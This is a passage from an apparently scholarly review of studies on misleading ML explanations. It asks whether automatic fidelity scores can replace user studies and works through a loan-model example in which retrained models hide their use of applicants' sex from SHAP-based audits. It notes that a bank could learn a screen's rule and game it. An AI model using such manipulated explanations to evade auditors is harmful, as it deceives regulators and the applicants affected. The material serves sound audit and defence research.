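| Main comparison | Wrong answers against right ones | False labels with and without an explanation |
| Best-supported finding | Citations make an explanation more trusted | An explanation makes a false label more misleading |
| Left open | Whether persuasive wording raised trust in wrong answers | Whether deliberate deception misleads more than an ordinary mistake |

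I find the headline study more convincing on whether explanations can mislead, because it recorded changes in belief and included people who saw only the label. The exam study is more useful for choosing which kinds of wording to test. Both studies concern falsehoods about the world, so they don't show whether people would notice that a loan model's explanation leaves out the applicant's sex. Both also used models that are now well behind the best, and current models may write more persuasive text.

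### Replacing participants with language models

A study like these takes hundreds of hours of people's time. A researcher could instead give a language model a description of a person, show it the honest or manipulated explanation and record its verdict, but none of the studies above shows that this would give the same results as real people. The predictor models used by Mayne and colleagues only forecast another model's answers, and Gemma-3-4B only rated texts. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gave a prediction task to both people and language models, so their results can be compared directly, but predicting a model's behaviour is different from being deceived by its explanation.

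A simulated participant may know too much. Strong language models can answer most of the exam questions that Fan and colleagues used, so a model playing a layperson may reject a wrong answer that would fool a real layperson. Telling the model to pretend ignorance doesn't guarantee that it will make the mistakes people make. A weaker model knows less, but it may also fail to follow the argument. The finding that the same explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones shows that the choice of model can greatly affect the results.

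Simulations could also match people's average ratings and still miss the effect of an attack. Suppose real regulators reject the discriminatory loan model 80% of the time after an honest explanation and 45% of the time after a manipulated one. Simulated regulators might reject it 80% of the time in both arms, because the language model detects that the manipulated explanation omits sex. They would match the real regulators in the honest arm but miss the 35-point drop in rejections that the manipulation caused.

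Running the simulation more often doesn't solve the problem either. A thousand runs of one model give a precise estimate of how that model responds, but they don't capture the differences among a thousand people. The confidence interval would be narrow but might be centred on the wrong value.

Simulation works better as a way to find dangerous explanations. Li and Yin trained a small network on people's decisions, and although its predictions were far from perfect, the explanations it selected changed other people's decisions. An auditor could similarly have a language model read several hundred versions of the bank's explanation and show the most convincing ones to real staff. She should add some that the simulation rated as harmless, because otherwise she would miss any of those that still mislead people.

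## Checking whether an automatic score can replace a user study

Auditors would save a lot of time and money if they could compute a score for each explanation and skip the user study. The disagreements described so far don't rule this out, because a score could be wrong about a few attacks and right about most. To replace a user study, a score would have to predict how people respond to explanation methods and attacks that nobody has tested on them. It would also have to work for new users. An explanation usually gets the same score whoever reads it, so if a list of weights misleads applicants but not lending officials, auditors need to know what the score means for each group.

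### Three different correlations

Researchers usually check a score by correlating it with people's performance, but the result depends on what they compare. In the invented example below, a network labels photographs of houses as sound or damaged. Two methods, A and B, produce heatmaps that people use to judge whether each label is right. Three attacks then manipulate method A's heatmaps.

| | Fidelity score | Correct judgements |
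|---|---|---|
| Method A, photographs 1 to 3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 70%, 75%, 80% |
| Method B, photographs 1 to 3 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 50%, 55%, 60% |
| Method A under attacks X, Y and Z (averages) | 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 | 45%, 75%, 45% |

Across photographs, the correlation is perfect for each method, so the score predicts well which of that method's heatmaps will help people most. Across methods, the score gives the wrong ranking, because B scores higher but people do worse with it. Across attacks, the correlation is zero. Pooling all six unattacked heatmaps gives a correlation of −0.71, which doesn't describe either method. An auditor who wants to know whether a new manipulation is dangerous needs the correlation across attacks, even if the correlation across photographs is high.

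The first two correlations also conflict in real data. Kares and colleagues computed seven automatic scores for the heatmaps that their 166 graduates used to estimate a network's accuracy on 12 kinds of image. The table shows two of the scores.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of the heatmap inside the object's box (higher is better) | Average error in people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
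| Grad-CAM | 0.127 | 0.39 | 18.1 points |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.069 | 0.44 | 20.3 points |
| LIME | 0.128 | 0.41 | 21.3 points |

Guided Backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven scores, including the deletion and box scores, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Within some methods, however, better scores went with smaller errors. This was true of the deletion score for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and of the box score for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation.

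The other scores did worse. Of the 21 combinations of score and method, 12 showed a significant relationship, and in seven of those a better score went with larger errors. Even these results are less certain than they look, because the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between kinds of image. It therefore treated hundreds of answers about 12 kinds of image as hundreds of separate tests of the score. In the comparison between methods, Grad-CAM may have won because it was easier to read. Participants saw its colours on top of the original photograph, while LIME showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation did not show it at all.

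A comparison of only a few methods is weak evidence that a score can replace a user study. With three methods, a score unrelated to people's performance will still rank the methods in the same order as the user study one time in six. With six items, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 20 it has to exceed 0.44. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared several human measures of how understandable six image networks are. One pair of measures correlated at 0.82 (p = 0.046) and another at 0.80 (p = 0.059), so only the first was significant even though the correlations were almost identical. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 0.03 to 0.98.

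A narrow range of scores has the opposite effect and can hide a real relationship. If r is the correlation over the full range and u is the spread of scores in the sample divided by their full spread, the sample will show about

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If r = 0.7 and the scores vary only a quarter as much as they could, r′ is 0.24. Baer and colleagues make this criticism of earlier comparisons, in which the methods often had similar scores and also differed in appearance. In their own experiment, people predicted 69.0% of the simulated AI's outputs with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% accuracy, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Researchers who compared only the 70% and 55% levels would have concluded that fidelity doesn't matter. If they had compared only fully correct heatmaps with those at 55%, they would have missed that most of the drop had already occurred by 70%.

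### Direct comparisons with people

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports one of the largest comparisons. The study showed 320 lay people photographs with a network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Half of the participants saw everyday objects and the rest saw dog breeds. Some participants were given only the photograph, label and confidence. Others also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, or the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

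The researchers then correlated people's accuracy with three box-overlap scores: the Pointing Game, IoU, and a pass-or-fail version of IoU. They did this for Grad-CAM and for extremal perturbation, which searches for the region that best preserves the label. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22.

These figures are weak evidence against the scores because, according to the appendix, only about two people saw each photograph with each kind of explanation, so the accuracy for a photograph was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. If only a third of the variation in accuracy between photographs were real and the rest came from who happened to see them, a true correlation of 0.38 would appear as 0.22. The scores also measure plausibility, so we can learn little about fidelity from the result.

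A more serious limit for anyone studying manipulation is that the correlations used only natural photographs that the network had labelled correctly, 150 in each dataset, so accepting the label was always right. If a heatmap had led everyone to accept every label, their accuracy would have been perfect. The correlations therefore can't show whether any score predicts overreliance.

The study included 150 attacked photographs in each dataset, all with wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding an explanation tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes on the attacked dogs. Since a third of the test photographs were attacked, we can calculate the size of the effect from the study's averages. People accepted about 32% of the wrong labels when they saw only the network's confidence, 35% with Grad-CAM, 41% with extremal perturbation and 42% with similar photographs, so most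 of the harm came from the last two. The figure was about 33% with a heatmap from a separate program that finds the main object without using the network.

This attack targeted the labels, and the heatmaps were ordinary explanations of a fooled network. The researchers noted that earlier work on attacking heatmaps had never tested the effect on the people who use them. They also tested 11 experts, who were right 77% of the time with similar photographs and 68% with Grad-CAM. Lay people were also more accurate with similar photographs when judging everyday objects (76% against 73%), but the expert groups had only five and six people, so this is weak evidence that findings carry over to new users.

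Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a fidelity score instead. After quality checks, they analysed answers from 723 of 1,150 people. Participants studied a network's outputs with heatmaps from one of six methods, then predicted its outputs on new pictures with the heatmaps hidden. The researchers measured usefulness by dividing these participants' accuracy by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, so a score of 1 means the heatmaps gave no benefit.

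| Method | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Simple gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The network that told huskies from wolves relied on the background, and heatmaps that highlighted the snow helped people notice this. No method gave a significant benefit with the foxes. The researchers report that no fidelity score predicted usefulness, although the plot in the main text uses only the deletion score. If anything, the methods with better deletion scores were less useful.

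With six methods, that negative trend could easily be chance. The table's rankings for the first two tasks are a stronger argument, because they are essentially unrelated (the rank correlation is about −0.1), and the simple gradient goes from joint last to joint first. The differences between methods on the leaves are small and partly noise. But if the best method does change with the task, no score that ranks the methods the same way on every task can predict usefulness, however well it measures fidelity.

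One automatic measure did better. Colin and colleagues used software to estimate how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. A heatmap that marks a fox's ear doesn't show what about the ear matters. Every method scored high on similarity with the foxes, so much of this relationship may come from differences between the three tasks. The measure might therefore predict on which tasks heatmaps are useless, but not which heatmap to choose.

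In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), 62 people and a network each tried to name the emotion in the same photographs of happy and angry faces, with all but the highest-ranked pixels hidden. People consistently did best with the pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, but no method was clearly best for the network.

The task measured whether people could recognise a face from a few pixels, so it does not show that Guided Backpropagation explains the network best. Guided Backpropagation tends to trace edges, and the outline of a smile is easy to read, but the method failed the weight-randomisation check. People's results on a task can therefore favour an explanation that reveals little about the model.

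In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) studied explanations such as "if the mushroom had smelled of almonds, the model would have called it edible", rather than heatmaps. They had 167 people rate 85 such explanations and compared the ratings with seven automatic scores, such as the number of features changed. Across all 85, only one score correlated significantly with people's ratings of overall quality, with a correlation of 0.31. That score measures how much closer the altered case is to examples of its new class than to examples of other classes.

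The direction of the relationships also changed with the subject. With mushrooms, four scores had negative correlations with ratings, some as strong as −0.64, while for obesity three scores had positive correlations of up to 0.52. With heart disease nothing was significant. (The paper describes a rating scale on which 1 is the best answer. Unless the researchers reversed it before the analysis, every sign means the opposite of what they conclude, though the instability remains.)

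Combining the seven scores didn't help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations, and most predicted ratings of new explanations less accurately than guessing the average rating. But each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, too few to fit seven scores reliably, and the study could be expected to detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The results show that the scores are not close substitutes for ratings, but a moderate relationship is still possible. Ratings are also a poor guide to whether people are misled.

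There is also a mathematical limit on how many uncorrelated scores can closely predict the same human outcome. If two scores are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with that outcome can't add up to more than 1, so at most one of the correlations can exceed 0.71. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for systems that read documents, found that infidelity and one other fidelity score had no correlation with the rest. Researchers who report that "fidelity" predicts what people do would therefore have to say which score they used.

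### Studies that report agreement

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a score designed for a particular task. The researchers train a program to do the task using the explanation, for instance to predict a model's output, and use the program's accuracy as the score. They compared the programs with people on three tasks and report that explanations that helped the programs also tended to help people. However, their user studies had only 20 people for each explanation setting and four settings per task, so they could confirm only large differences. This kind of score is more promising than a general fidelity score because it can change with the task, as the usefulness of explanations did in experiments by Colin, Fel and colleagues. But a program can also use differences between weights that are too small for a person to see.

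An automatic score's agreement with a user study means little if the study is poor. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people could tell what individual parts of nine image networks respond to. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a part and pictures that didn't, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues report that a later automatic version of this test correlates with people's results.

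They then repeated the human test, replacing the strongly activating pictures with ones that carried almost no information. Chance was 50%, but people chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by elimination. The first network had scored higher in the original test, 83% to 80%, but the second scored further above its new baseline, by 27 points compared with 23. An automatic score that matched the original human results would therefore also have ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

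Researchers can also fit a score directly to human judgements. With the method in *AutoMetrics* (2025), they need only about 80 labelled examples to build scores that track people's ratings of AI output, though it was not tested on explanations. Its developers warn that such scores can pick up quirks of the data instead of quality. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in the data used to evaluate explanations automatically, and acknowledges that people could use them to inflate scores. A bank that wants a high score has good reason to look for shortcuts that an honest developer may never come across.

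### How many studies have tested manipulated explanations both ways

At least five studies have computed a score and tested people on the same manipulated explanations: the experiments on bail rules, biographies, weights steered by a model of human behaviour, and false film-review labels, and Kamath and colleagues' survey of attacked flower pictures. Each study tested at most a few manipulations and used a different score and a different human outcome, so we can't use them to calculate a correlation between scores and human outcomes across attacks.

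A few other experiments come close to testing this. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers showed 327 people explanations deliberately generated with high and low fidelity. The effect on trust depended on fidelity, the system's accuracy and the user. Baer and colleagues list three more experiments, and in all of them deliberately wrong explanations harmed performance. Those three compared right explanations with wrong ones, so they can't show whether a score of 0.8 is safer than one of 0.7.

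To validate automatic scores properly, researchers would take perhaps 30 attacks of several types, compute the scores for each, and measure how many people each one misleads. They would choose a scoring formula using some types of attack and test its predictions on the other types. The answer would still be rough, because with 30 attacks an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73.

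### Whether fidelity should predict usefulness at all

Defenders of fidelity scores can reply that all these comparisons miss the point. Fidelity was never meant to measure usefulness, and a faithful explanation may be too complicated to use. Colin, Fel and colleagues give the extreme case themselves: a complete list of a network's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful and nobody could learn anything from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, accordingly treats usefulness to people as a separate dimension, measured by

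P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

On this view, a fidelity score can correlate weakly with user-study results without being faulty, because it measures something other than how people respond to explanations.

The reply is right about what fidelity means, and the scores still have an important use. If the loan model reverses decisions when only the sex entry changes, a list of weights without sex is missing a factor that affects those decisions, regardless of what participants think of the list. A user study could not have established this, so the low correlations are no reason to stop running such tests.

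But anyone who gives this reply also concedes that a fidelity score can't replace a user study. If fidelity and usefulness are separate, a high fidelity score can't be evidence that people will understand an explanation or resist a false one. Developers who report better scores as better explanations for users are therefore making an unsupported inference, which Baer and colleagues say is common in the field.

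Most of the comparisons also concern honest explanations, where the aim is to find the most helpful one. Screening for manipulation doesn't require a high correlation. A score that is useless for ranking six honest methods can still detect most of the attacks that hide a forbidden feature. A screening score should be judged by how many dangerous attacks it misses, which a small study with people can estimate directly.

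### Dividing the work between scores and people

In the loan example, suppose the researchers retrain the discriminatory model in 1,000 different ways, each meant to hide that it uses applicants' sex. All 1,000 versions still discriminate and make nearly the same decisions as the original. The numbers from here on are invented.

To screen the attacks, software computes the SHAP weights for each version and checks the rank of sex. In 40 versions, sex is no longer among the five largest weights, so the screen keeps these attacks as potentially dangerous. It discards the other 960 on the assumption that staff who see sex in the top five will reject the model.

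That theory may be wrong, because people might overlook sex if it is in fifth place with a very short bar. The researchers therefore test all 40 remaining attacks on people, along with 60 of the 960 discarded attacks, chosen at random.

Each attack is tested on 20 lay participants, who each see one explanation and approve or reject the model. With honest weights, 20% of people approve, and the researchers want to find attacks that raise this to 60% or more. They call an attack misleading if at least 9 of its 20 participants approve. This rule wrongly flags only 1% of attacks that have no effect and catches 94% of those that raise approval to 60%, but it would miss about 60% of those that raise approval to 40%.

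Testing the 100 attacks takes 2,000 people, plus a group that sees the honest weights to confirm the 20% figure. Testing all 1,000 attacks would have taken 20,000 people.

| | Attacks | Tested on people | Found misleading | Estimated total misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived the screen | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Discarded by the screen | 960 | 60 | 3 | 48 |

The screen kept only about a third of the misleading attacks. It kept 24, and the sample suggests it discarded another 48, since three of the sampled attacks were misleading and each represents 960/60 = 16 discarded attacks. Only 5% of the discarded attacks were misleading, compared with 60% of those kept, but the discarded pile was so much larger that it contained most of the misleading attacks.

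The estimate is also very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for 3 out of 60 is 1.0% to 13.9%, or between about 10 and 134 missed attacks. The screen could therefore have caught from 15% to 71% of the misleading attacks. The researchers should retest the three attacks on new participants, since one might be a false alarm.

Finding no misleading attacks in the sample of 60 would not prove the screen safe either, because there could still be more than 40 among the 960. To be 95% confident that there are fewer than 10, the researchers would have to test about 250 and find none.

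Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by sampling unevenly. If they suspect the danger lies in attacks where sex ranks fourth or fifth, they can test a larger share of those and a smaller share of the rest, then weight each result by the number of attacks it represents. Every discarded attack still needs some chance of being selected, because otherwise the estimate won't cover kinds of failure that nobody suspected.

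Suppose sex ranked fifth in all three missed attacks. The researchers could then change the screen to keep every version in which sex ranks below third. They would need a fresh random sample to estimate what the new rule misses, since they designed it around the old failures.

The choice of score also affects which manipulations are missed. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* examined the disguise built by Slack and colleagues and found that one measure of fidelity stayed high during the attack while another fell. A screen based on the first measure would have discarded the attack as harmless. Sometimes no threshold works well. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) altered known segments of recordings and checked whether LIME found the ones responsible for the output. Explanations that found the right segment had only slightly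 higher fidelity scores on average than those that didn't, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

The final step is to show the most misleading attacks from both groups to staff who approve lending models, using the full design with honest weights and a fair model for comparison. This step should also include a few attacks that fooled no lay participants, because explanations that fool lay people may not fool these staff, and vice versa.

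The estimate of 48 missed attacks applies only to these 1,000 versions of the model. If the bank learns the rule, it can try to produce explanations that keep sex in fifth place and that the screen would classify as harmless. A regulator who uses such a screen every year would have to test a random sample of what the screen discards each time, with new participants.
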